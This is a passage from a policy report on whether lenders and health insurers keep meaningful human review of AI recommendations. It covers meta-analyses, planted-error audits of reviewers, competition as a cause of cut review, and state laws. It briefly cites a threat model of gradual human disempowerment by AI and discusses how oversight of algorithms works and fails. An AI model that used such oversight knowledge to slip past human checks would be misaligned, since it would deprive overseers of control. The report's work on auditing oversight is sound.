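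The small-business lender's results are also positive but harder to interpret. Across 18,490 loans, 24 officers earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the software's terms. The officers lent about 27% more per borrower, at lower interest rates and for longer. Most of the difference in profit came from the larger loans, so the lender might have gained some of it by raising the software's limits. The 12,109 yuan estimate also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the software's terms.

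Each of those officers held an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The study is therefore evidence for interviewing applicants, which costs much more than signing a recommendation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, whereas AI predictions on average did not. An examiner should ask a firm what information its reviewers can get about a case that its software does not have.

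### The average across many experiments

The largest summaries of this research express results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets out, the result depended on which was better alone. The combination gained when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54), as in the example of the firm with improved software.

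Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the exercise on 420 newer papers, all about generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is closer to what a regulator needs than the first, which supporters of review may quote, because a firm that cuts review leaves the software working alone. Few experiments tested the AI by itself, so the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects.

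The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though it did not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The finding favors having software gather the evidence from a medical record while a clinician judges whether the treatment is necessary. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average can predict how reviewers will perform at a particular insurer.

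### The case against requiring oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents about human oversight of algorithms, mostly in government. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise does harm by making flawed software look safe enough to adopt.

A promise of human oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the officials who chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it. An insurer could similarly praise its software's consistency when selling policies, then blame the doctor who signed the denial when a patient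 sues.

Human review can serve purposes besides accuracy. A reviewer can hear new facts, give reasons for a decision and be held to those reasons. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A refused applicant may reasonably want that chance even if reviewers do not improve decisions on average.

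This reply holds only if the reviewer examines the case. In the Cigna vitamin D case, only the outside doctor's review helped the patient. When a reviewer signs off without examining the case, the patient knows whom to complain about but is no more likely to get the decision corrected.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee a particular algorithm before adopting it, and then keep monitoring the people who oversee it. The proposal does not remove people from decisions, and it is compatible with a minimum-review rule. A regulator could accept the value of having someone to answer to and still require a firm to prove that its reviewers catch errors.

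### Reviewing only where it reduces expected loss

Another proposal is to use a human reviewer or other safeguard only when the expected loss it prevents is at least as large as its extra cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule for AI agents that take actions such as editing code or changing databases. In tests on 1,000 real coding tasks, controls based on the rule reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

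For an insurance claim, the test could be written as:

Chance the recommendation is wrong × chance the reviewer corrects it × loss avoided ≥ cost of review

If 10% of denials are wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those, reviewing the denial of a $16,000 nursing-facility stay prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × $16,000 = $960, far more than the $75 cost of half an hour of a doctor's time. At the same rates, reviewing the denial of a $135 nerve test prevents an expected loss of $8.10, less than the $12.50 cost of five minutes of the doctor's time. The proposal would keep review for the stay and drop it for the test.

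Whether the reviewer improves decisions depends on whose losses are counted. An insurer that counted only its own losses would review approvals but not denials. A regulator using this test would have to include the patient's loss.

The firm must also estimate which recommendations are likely to be wrong. If it sends reviewers only the cases where its model is least certain, nobody will see the cases where the model is confident but wrong. Extra review can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a loan applicant whom a model would narrowly approve. The model's uncertainty triggers a review, and the lender's employee refuses the loan. If employees do this more often to applicants from one group, the review leaves that group worse off. Any firm that reviews selectively should therefore check a random sample of the unreviewed cases and compare how reviewers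 change recommendations across groups.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

As with a lender's exception rate, two very different firms can report the same low override rate:

| Hypothetical firm | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 400 |
| Share that reviewers correct | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
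| Wrong decisions that remain | 10 | 360 |

Green reports that European and British data-protection guidance warns against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decision may then count as solely automated. A regulator who set a fixed agreement rate above which decisions count as solely automated would treat A and B alike. A minimum override rate would be worse, because A's reviewers could meet it only by changing correct decisions.

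*The Power of Disagreement* provides a real example of the same problem. When evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, they disagreed with it about as often as before but chose better cases for doing so, an improvement the override rate would not have shown.

### Planting known errors

An examiner can distinguish A from B by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. The examiner needs 100 requests that the insurer should approve, such as old cases that independent doctors all agreed to approve from the file alone. The examiner changes the identifying details, attaches a recommendation to deny each one, and mixes them with 4,900 new requests that the software has recommended denying. Reviewers do not know which cases are planted, and the insurer blocks any letters about the planted cases.

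Suppose two randomly chosen groups of reviewers work through the same 5,000 cases. One group has 30 seconds per case, still 25 times Cigna's reported average, and the other has ten minutes. Independent doctors then check every real case in which a reviewer changed the recommendation. The results below are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical result | 30 seconds per case | Ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
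| Reviewers' time | 42 hours | 833 hours |
| Planted errors caught | 22 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| 95% confidence interval | 14% to 30% | 73% to 89% |
| Real recommendations changed correctly | 33 | 120 |
| Real recommendations changed by mistake | 10 | 30 |
| Override rate on real cases | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. A simple formula for it is the catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors). For the faster group this gives 0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100), or 0.22 ± 0.08. The two groups' intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The formula is unreliable when reviewers catch almost none or almost all of the errors, so an examiner should use an exact method in those cases.

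The catch rate also helps interpret the override rate, because together they give an estimate of how many errors the software made. If the faster group catches 22% of errors and correctly changed 33 real recommendations, the software probably made about 33 ÷ 0.22 = 150 errors. The slower group's figures give almost the same estimate, 120 ÷ 0.81 = 148. About 117 wrong denials would therefore remain after the quick review and about 28 after the longer one.

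Ten-minute reviews take 792 more hours, which cost about $119,000 at $150 an hour, and correct 87 more real errors. That is roughly $1,400 per extra correction, before counting the 20 extra mistaken approvals. The expense is worthwhile if each error costs a patient a $16,000 stay, but not if the insurer owes $135.

Planting errors takes less work than finding real ones. With about 3% of recommendations wrong, independent doctors would have to read about 3,300 files to find 100 real errors. But the planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. If the examiner uses glaring mistakes, the catch rate will be too high, and the estimate of the software's real errors will be too low. Reviewers may also concentrate harder if they know when a test is under way, so the examiner should spread the planted cases over several months.

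Mistaken changes matter as much as caught errors, since a reviewer who reversed every denial would catch all 100 planted errors. The test is also too small to judge individual reviewers. If five reviewers split the cases, each sees about 20 planted errors, and the confidence interval for the catch rate of a reviewer who catches 16 runs from 62% to 98%.

Extra time may not help reviewers catch more errors. If the ten-minute group had also caught only 22 errors, the examiner should check whether the file contains the information reviewers need, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether the firm penalizes them for disagreeing with the software.

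## Testing whether competition is the cause

A firm that cuts useful human review may be responding to pressure from rivals, or it may be keeping the savings as profit. Legislators need to know which, because only firms under that pressure have a reason to welcome a rule that binds every firm.

### The claim and its predictions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage" against companies that hand substantial control to AI, and perhaps to become unable to compete at all. By their argument, a firm would lose business by keeping its human reviewers, even if its managers wanted to keep them.

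Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons to expect the pressure to grow. A firm can copy software cheaply, while a human expert needs years of training. Once firms expect to automate a task, they invest less in the people who do it, which makes automation more likely. This is a forecast about increasingly capable AI across the whole economy, so it needs testing before anyone applies it to lenders and insurers.

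If competition is causing firms to cut human review, review should be thinnest where profit margins are tight and rivals are numerous. When one firm cuts review, its rivals should follow. And when a regulator imposes the same requirement on every firm, review should recover without any firm losing customers to the others.

### Other explanations

| Explanation | Why a firm would cut review | What to expect if it is right |
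|---|---|---|
| Market power | Customers have few alternatives, so the firm loses little business by treating them badly | Thinner review where rivals are few |
| Fixed payments per member | The insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care | Thin review at every insurer paid this way, with or without rivals |
| Investor pressure | Managers have profit targets to meet | Thinner review at companies with shareholders than at nonprofits |
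| Contractor incentives | The insurer hires another company to review requests and rewards it for savings | Different results depending on how insurers pay their contractors |
| Better automation | Software decides at least as well as the reviewers did | Less review without more wrong decisions |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a fixed payment makes each denial profitable, and competition may then force a reluctant insurer to pursue that profit. Fixed payments help explain why prior authorization is common in Medicare Advantage and rare in traditional Medicare, a contrast KFF describes. They can't easily explain why one Medicare Advantage insurer denies far more than another, because the government pays both this way.

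### Large insurers and small ones

In June 2026 the health department's inspector general compared the 19 largest Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024, in HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The three largest denied more than most of the others:

| Insurer | Rehabilitation hospital requests denied | Long-term acute care hospital requests denied |
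|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS | 51% | 80% |
| 16 smaller insurers | 41% | 42% |

Market power seems to explain these results better than pressure from many rivals does. The three largest insurers held 58% of Medicare Advantage membership in 2023, up from 32% for the top three in 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If having many rivals made insurers strict, the companies that dominate the market should not be the strictest.

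But a national market share is a poor measure of competition. Members choose among the plans sold where they live, and two firms were enough to create the pressure in the earlier payoff table. The three large insurers could be competing hard for members in the same counties, while a small insurer elsewhere has loyal members and little pressure from rivals. To test the first prediction, a researcher would need to know how many rivals each insurer faces in each place.

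A company's size can also affect when it automates, for reasons unrelated to competition. Suppose a review tool costs $5 million a year to build and run. An insurer that handles 500,000 requests a year pays $10 per request, and one that handles 20,000 pays $250. The large insurer would automate first even if it had no competitors.

Some smaller insurers also had high denial rates. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that Highmark denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, and that Highmark and Molina both had high denial rates for rehabilitation hospitals. Highmark's 73% is based on only 63 requests, but its 95% confidence interval, about 62% to 84%, is still far above the smaller insurers' 42%. Highmark is a nonprofit, so shareholder pressure cannot fully explain high denial rates.

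A more basic problem is that the inspector general measured denials, and a high denial rate does not prove thin review, because careful reviewers may be applying a strict standard. HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) describes an earlier audit of traditional Medicare, which concluded that 84% of the money it examined had paid for rehabilitation-hospital care that was not reasonable and necessary. The hospitals objected, and the inspector general revisited the question with them and CMS. The new audit's title indicates that people interpreted unclear requirements differently. Two insurers could therefore read the same file with equal care and reach opposite decisions.

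Appeals don't resolve this, because the overturn rate for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The inspector general called the reason for the differences in denial rates "unclear" and plans to examine a sample of case files, which should provide much better evidence.

### Whether strictness spreads

The Senate subcommittee's figures for 2019 and 2022 make it possible to check the second prediction. In this table, the inspector general's results for June 2024 follow them:

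| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospitals: UnitedHealthcare | 43.6% | 71.4% | 66% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals: Humana | 55.4% | 51.3% | 54% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals: CVS | 39.3% | 48.1% | 51% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals: UnitedHealthcare | 53.7% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals: Humana | 57.3% | 61.4% | 72% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals: CVS | 61.7% | 72.5% | 80% |

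The best evidence that higher denial rates spread between insurers comes from long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose by 30 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and Humana and CVS then raised theirs by 11 and 8 points. But UnitedHealthcare's rate fell by 13 points while theirs rose, although competition should have given it a reason to stay strict. For rehabilitation hospitals, Humana's denial rate was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019. For nursing facilities, UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, while Humana's fell from 7.1% to 6.3% and CVS's rose by less than a point. If the insurers were following each other, they did so very unevenly.

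The comparison is rough, since the first two columns cover full years and the third covers one month. Insurers also couldn't easily copy each other's denial rates, because those rates were not public. A stricter rival would have affected them mainly through its lower premiums or better benefits.

In July 2026 letters to the insurers, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) argued that the impact of prior authorization on post-acute care had "if anything, intensified." As evidence, the letter to UnitedHealthcare cites a rise in the company's denial rate for nursing facilities from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, which is too small to mean much. The letter does not mention that the company's other two denial rates fell. The letter to CVS gives 80% as the company's denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals, but that is its rate for long-term acute care hospitals.

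New CMS rules also provided a partial test of the third prediction when they took effect for all Medicare Advantage insurers on January 1, 2024. Insurers may no longer refuse post-acute care in a particular setting if the patient meets traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. Humana's chief financial officer told investors that the company expected to approve more inpatient requests as a result. Five months later, Humana and CVS were denying a larger share of requests for both kinds of hospital than in 2022, and only UnitedHealthcare was denying a smaller share.

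This result is only weak evidence against an easy recovery. The rules changed the coverage criteria but did not require reviewers to spend a set amount of time on each case. Hospitals may also have submitted weaker requests because they expected more approvals, which would raise the denial rate even if insurers had become more generous.

Insurers have sometimes followed each other in easing requirements. Aetna and Humana eased some prior authorization requirements in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare announced in 2023 that it would cut its prior authorization volume by nearly 20%. The subcommittee attributes these changes to complaints from doctors and the public. None of the changes reduced the requirements for post-acute care, which few people think about when they choose a plan. Strict requirements can also lead hospitals to drop an insurer. In a March 2024 survey, 19% of health systems had stopped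 accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023. Competition may therefore protect patients only where members and hospitals can see what an insurer is doing.

### Differences between contractors

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for competing insurers, denied 14% of the nursing-facility requests it handled in June 2024, according to HHS OIG. Insurers that made these decisions in-house denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%, so outsourcing alone doesn't make decisions stricter.

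NaviHealth may have received harder cases, such as more requests from nursing-home residents. Denial rates were 40% for residents, 11% for everyone else and 12% overall, so residents made up roughly 3% of requests. NaviHealth handled half of all requests. Even if it had received every resident's request, these would have been about 7% of its cases and raised its denial rate by about two points. The gap in denial rates is three points with the in-house teams and five with the other contractors, so the difference in patients could explain part of the gap but probably not all.

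NaviHealth's extra denials do not seem to have been better justified. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, compared with 95% of all nursing-facility denials.

Humana's experience makes it harder to blame the contractor alone. Humana has used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet it denied no more than 7.1% of nursing-facility requests in any year from 2019 to 2022. The contract may not have covered every admission decision, but a contractor may also behave differently for different clients, depending on what they ask for and how they pay.

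An examiner would need the contracts to test contractor incentives, because a fixed fee per case gives a contractor a reason to work quickly, and a share of the savings gives it a reason to deny. The examiner could then compare naviHealth's decisions on similar patients from UnitedHealthcare and from its competitors, since denials for UnitedHealthcare members save money for naviHealth's parent company, whereas naviHealth benefits from denials for other insurers' members only through its contracts.

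### Cost pressure inside CVS

CVS's internal documents provide more direct evidence of motive. In April 2021, managers who wanted $19.5 million in savings for their Medicare bid gave a utilization management team about a week to identify the savings and list what the company would have to stop doing. Bids were due in early June.

The largest saving on the team's list came from Post-Acute Analytics, an AI tool for monitoring patients and reducing spending on nursing-facility stays. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November 2021 the forecast was $77.3 million. CVS also planned to create a new medical review team and judge that team partly on how much it reduced stays in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. The company ended the analytics program in 2023.

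The reference to the bid is the best support in these documents for the competition hypothesis, because bids help determine what each plan can offer members. But an insurer with no rivals would also want to save $19.5 million. The messages the subcommittee quotes are about a savings target and a deadline, not a rival's premiums or review practices.

Competition is even less necessary to explain a decision CVS made in March 2022. CVS had considered requiring fewer prior authorizations but "de-prioritized" the idea because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward." The profit from denials is enough to explain that choice. Competition could have added to the pressure if CVS expected its rivals to keep their own requirements, because relaxing its requirements would then have left it with higher costs than theirs.

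Of these documents, a staffing plan from January 2019 comes closest to measuring review. In the division that included its Medicare Advantage members, CVS expected requests for procedures to grow by 16% that year while the review team shrank from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have 28% more requests and about 22% less time for each one. CVS could have avoided this by letting software approve about 22% of requests, and it was developing tools that could do so. One of them, Project Moses, did not start until August 2020, and then only for a limited number of procedures.

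### Evidence from other markets

The strongest causal evidence comes from garages that test cars' emissions. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests and also sell repairs, so they want drivers to come back. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared pass rates on 28 million tests at 11,423 garages with the number of competitors nearby. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency. New garages were the most likely to become lenient in response to competition, which had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

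Cars in areas with many garages might be cleaner, so the researchers also compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 get a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can fake by testing a different car. Newer cars get a computerized test that is harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars, which suggests that cheating was responsible. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail the test pass it through fraud, but competition causes only part of that fraud.

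The garages provide good evidence that competition can weaken a check that the law requires, especially when customers reward the firm for weakening it and the regulator can't see it. But drivers want a lenient test, just as patients want an approval, so applying the result directly to insurers would predict too many approvals.

It applies better to contractors. An insurer that wants fewer approvals is in the same position as the driver, and contractors competing for its business have a reason to approve fewer requests. The fit is still imperfect, because naviHealth, which handles half the nursing-facility requests, denied more than its smaller competitors.

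The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, so an agency can attract business by giving generous ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

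However, Fitch may have won more business in industries that differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The ratings evidence therefore supports the claim much less strongly than the emissions tests do.

Ratings of governments' debt give some support to the third prediction. Alsakka's *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* used ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did, so more competition evidently doesn't always make incumbents more lenient. The study also found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business, as one would expect from a rule that covers everyone if the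 competition hypothesis is right.

Research on misconduct in general is also mixed. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers, measuring competition by each company's market share and the number of similar models on sale. But firms can also weaken a safeguard by agreeing not to compete on it. For example, three German carmakers coordinated to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, which left more trunk space and increased pollution. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing. An insurer could specialize by becoming known for treating one group of patients well.

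Competition among lenders can weaken screening even if no lender cuts review, because applicants rejected by one lender can try another. Suppose each lender wrongly approves 20% of the applicants who will default, and the lenders' mistakes are independent. An applicant who will default has a 20% chance of getting a loan if they try one lender, 49% if they try three (1 − 0.8³), and 74% if they try six. The real increase would be smaller because lenders use similar credit data and make similar mistakes.

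This gives a lender a reason to look more carefully, because many of its applicants may be people whom other lenders have refused. But good applicants may accept the first offer they receive, so the lender also has a reason to decide quickly. Whichever reason is stronger, the extra mistakes are loans that a lender should have refused, so they do not support the claim that competition causes wrongful refusals.

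### A study that would settle the question

We lack evidence on how review quality changes when competition changes. Comparing counties with many insurers to counties with few would not be enough, because an insurer with one national review team may cut review for everyone in response to competition in a few places. The comparison would then show no difference.

CMS could instead run an experiment in 150 local markets, divided at random into three groups of 50. It would change nothing in the first group. In each market in the second group, it would choose one insurer at random and require that insurer to have a doctor spend at least ten minutes examining each case before denying it. In the third group, every insurer would have to do this. The rule would depend on the member's address, so a national review team would have to handle cases from different markets differently.

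CMS would then track premiums, benefits, membership and profits over several annual bids. It would also log review times and plant known errors, as described in the previous section. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | If one insurer must comply | If every insurer must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | It raises premiums or cuts benefits, and loses members to rivals | Costs rise for all of them, and few members switch |
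| Market power | It earns less but keeps its members | All of them earn less, and few members switch |
| Better automation | The extra review corrects few errors | The extra review corrects few errors |

Fixed payments would make denials profitable in all three groups, so the experiment would show whether competition adds to the motive to deny. CMS could check whether cuts in review spread between insurers by seeing whether an insurer's rivals cut their own review when only that insurer has to comply. It could test the remaining explanations by comparing nonprofits with shareholder-owned companies, and contractors paid per case with contractors paid from savings.

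A cheaper study would compare established insurers' review times before and after a new insurer enters some of their markets. Suppose the average falls from 12 minutes to 8 for members in those markets, and from 12 to 11 for members in similar markets elsewhere. The estimated effect of entry is then a three-minute reduction. This is less convincing than an experiment, because insurers choose which markets to enter and may prefer places where costs are already changing. The study also works only if insurers vary their review by market.

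In July 2026, the Senate subcommittee wrote to UnitedHealthcare and CVS to ask how many post-acute requests they had received in each year since 2023, and how many employees, contractors and doctors had evaluated them. With those figures, an examiner could at least calculate whether the average caseload per reviewer has grown.

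## Writing a rule that requires human review

A legislature can require human review without first determining why firms cut it, but it has to define the requirement. A law that only required insurers to have a person review every denial would not specify whether a reduced payment counts as a denial, what the person has to read, or whether one click on a batch of 50 is enough.

Most of the American rules concern health insurance. CMS issued a rule for Medicare Advantage in April 2023 that has applied since January 2024, and its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains how the rule affects AI. California's governor signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), or SB 1120, in September 2024. Other states have followed, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven laws from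 that year alone. One of the most demanding bills, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), passed the House in March 2026 but died in the Senate.

### Which decisions the rule covers

SB 1120 applies when a health plan denies, delays or modifies care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity, whether before, during or after treatment. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635 H-8080* (2026), a House amendment to the state's bill, is narrower and restricts AI only in prior authorization. Cigna refused to pay for the vitamin D test after it was done, so a rule limited to prior authorization would not have covered that refusal.

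A rule limited to medical necessity also gives insurers a reason to describe refusals differently. An insurer that refuses a blood test as "not medically necessary" needs a clinician to make the decision, but one that says the diagnosis code does not support payment can argue that nobody made a medical judgment. California's phrase "in whole or in part" reduces this problem because the rule still applies when medical necessity is only one of the reasons for a refusal. Florida's bill avoided the problem by covering every denied claim and reduced payment, whatever the reason, at health maintenance organizations, workers' compensation carriers and most other insurers.

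A rule needs separate wording for reduced payments because a firm can pay less without denying a claim or application. Health insurers often do this by downcoding, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. If software changes 100,000 office visits from a $180 code to a $120 code, the insurer saves $6 million and its denial rate stays the same. Indiana's HB 1271 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding unless a health professional reviews the patient's medical record, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

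Delay can do as much harm as refusal. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026), the final version of the act, defines "downgrade" to include changing an urgent request to a standard one. California, for example, gives plans 72 hours to decide an urgent request and five business days to decide others, so changing a complete urgent request that arrived on a Thursday to a standard one would move the deadline from Sunday to the following Thursday.

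These American rules do not cover underwriting, so none of them would require human review when software sets too high a price for a person's policy or loan.

### Who reviews

SB 1120 requires the reviewer to be a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues." The Medicare Advantage rule similarly requires expertise appropriate to the service, according to ACAAI's *2023 MA Final Rule* (2023), a summary by an association of allergists. CMS expects the reviewer to have training, certification or clinical experience in the field. However, a registered nurse can qualify, and plans decide what expertise each case needs.

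Doctors' groups wanted reviewers to share the treating doctor's specialty. CMS declined to require this, according to The Hospitalist. A same-specialty rule makes sense for an unusual heart operation, but an insurer doesn't need a specialist to check whether a patient can walk to the bathroom unaided. The flexible standard is cheaper, but it lets the insurer initially decide whether its own reviewer was competent.

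In its bill, the Florida House of Representatives defined the reviewer by authority instead of training. A "qualified human professional" was anyone allowed under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny a claim who could exercise that authority over the claim in question. This definition suited a bill that also covered car and home insurance, where the right reviewer is an adjuster. But the bill did not require medical knowledge, so for medical claims the definition would have added nothing to the requirements of other laws.

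Georgia's new law is vague about who decides. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars software from issuing an adverse decision until a person qualified as a review agent conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates." Silverboard and colleagues summarize this as review and approval by a licensed provider, but the bill requires only participation. A clinician who answered one question from the agent would arguably have participated. The bill also prevents software from superseding the clinician's judgment, but does not stop the agent from doing so. Illinois is stricter. According to KFF, only a clinical peer may make an adverse decision there based on medical necessity.

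### What the reviewer must examine

A clinician deciding under SB 1120 must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. CMS has a similar list for Medicare Advantage. It also lets an insurer use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay in post-acute care, but the insurer may not end cover on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition before it issues the notice ending cover.

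The case of Carol Clemens, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, shows when this step would matter. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) recounts her allegations. Clemens entered a nursing facility after a collapse, and her doctor prescribed a stay until at least January 18, 2024. On December 28, ten days into the stay, the insurer refused to pay for more, although she could not eat solid food or walk without help. She lost her appeal, went home on January 3, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. Under the new rule, which took effect four days after the refusal, the insurer would have needed a current assessment showing that she no longer required the facility's level of care.

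Some laws specify what the software must consider but not what the reviewer must read. Alabama's SB 63 requires insurers that use AI in prior authorization to base their decisions on the patient's medical history and circumstances. A program that scans the whole record could help an insurer meet that requirement even if the person who signs the denial reads none of it. SB 1120 prohibits software from relying solely on a group dataset and separately lists what the clinician must consider.

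### Whether the reviewer must reason independently

Florida's bill had the strictest requirement for independent review. Before denying a claim that AI had helped to process, the reviewer would have had to analyze the facts and the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system," check the accuracy of the software's output, and then determine that the claim was not payable. Utah's SB 319, which is less detailed, requires health professionals to make adverse decisions using their own medical judgment, which AI recommendations may not dictate.

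Neither requirement specifies when the reviewer may see the recommendation. A doctor who reads "deny" before studying the record may believe they reached their own view even if the recommendation influenced them. A drafter could require the reviewer to enter a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. This order helped participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

A reviewer who had to analyze the facts independently of any AI might also have to give up software that saves time, although Florida's bill also said that insurers could use AI to assist with claims. UnitedHealthcare's testers found that software saved six to ten minutes per case by pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence. Under a clearer rule, software could find and organize the evidence, and reviewers could see the full record but not the software's recommendation.

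Formal independence also does little if the firm penalizes reviewers for disagreeing with the software. SB 1120 prohibits software from replacing a provider's decision-making, but it does not mention performance targets like naviHealth's 1% limit on deviation from forecast lengths of stay. A legislature could address this pressure by prohibiting firms from basing reviewers' targets, pay or discipline on how closely their decisions match the software's output.

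### What the firm records

Florida's bill would have required insurers to record the reviewer's name, title, address and identifying number, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it, including anything the software supplied. CMS has said less about records, but according to ACAAI, it expects the case file to contain the documents relevant to the medical necessity review.

The time of each decision can show an examiner that denials were signed in a batch, such as 50 by one doctor in the same minute. But the doctor might have read all 50 files that morning and signed them together after lunch. The examiner could check this only if the law also required a record of when the reviewer opened each file.

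Software can write a plausible explanation for any denial, so a rule could require the reviewer to identify the fact in the record that decided the case, such as a therapist's note that the patient climbed a flight of stairs on March 3. An examiner can check that fact against the file more easily than a statement that the patient "no longer meets the criteria."

### What the person affected is told

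In California, the plan must give the patient a clear explanation of the decision, the criteria it used and the clinical reasons. It must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. A reviewer who may have to defend a denial to another doctor has some reason to read the file first.

According to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, the Florida bill would have given claimants a telephone number, an email address and the reviewer's identifying number instead of a name. A committee had made this change to an earlier version. It protects reviewers from harassment but makes them harder to question. The insurer would also have had to state in each letter that AI was not the sole basis for its decision, but it could have used the same sentence every time, which would have told claimants almost nothing about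 their own cases.

Medicare Advantage insurers must give specific reasons for a denial. According to Ziegler, broad language with references to regulations has generally been enough in practice. Ziegler also cites CMS audits, reported in 2018, that found nearly half of the insurers sending incorrect or incomplete denial letters. Patients who do not understand a denial are less likely to contest it. In 2023, patients appealed only 11.7% of 3.2 million prior authorization denials, and in a survey that year, 35% of Medicare beneficiaries were unsure whether they had a right to appeal.

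Patients have a stronger position when a plan stops covering nursing-facility or home health care. If the patient uses the fast appeal for these decisions, the plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct and give a detailed explanation. That will be difficult if the plan has not examined the patient's current condition.

### "Not the sole basis" and "a clinician decides"

Many of these laws use one of two phrases. Iowa's amendment lets AI conduct the initial review of a request but not be "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it. California requires a licensed clinician to make the determination. Both phrases sound as if they would prevent nominal review.

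Suppose a doctor opens a screen listing 50 claims that software has recommended denying. The doctor reads none of the files and, after a minute, clicks once to deny them all.

Under the "sole basis" wording, the outcome depends on what counts as a basis. A regulator could argue that the doctor contributed no reasons, so the software's output was the only basis. The insurer could reply that the decision also rested on the doctor's approval. It could strengthen this reply with a trivial check, such as having a clerk confirm that the patient's name matches the policy. The regulator would then have to show that the check did not influence the result.

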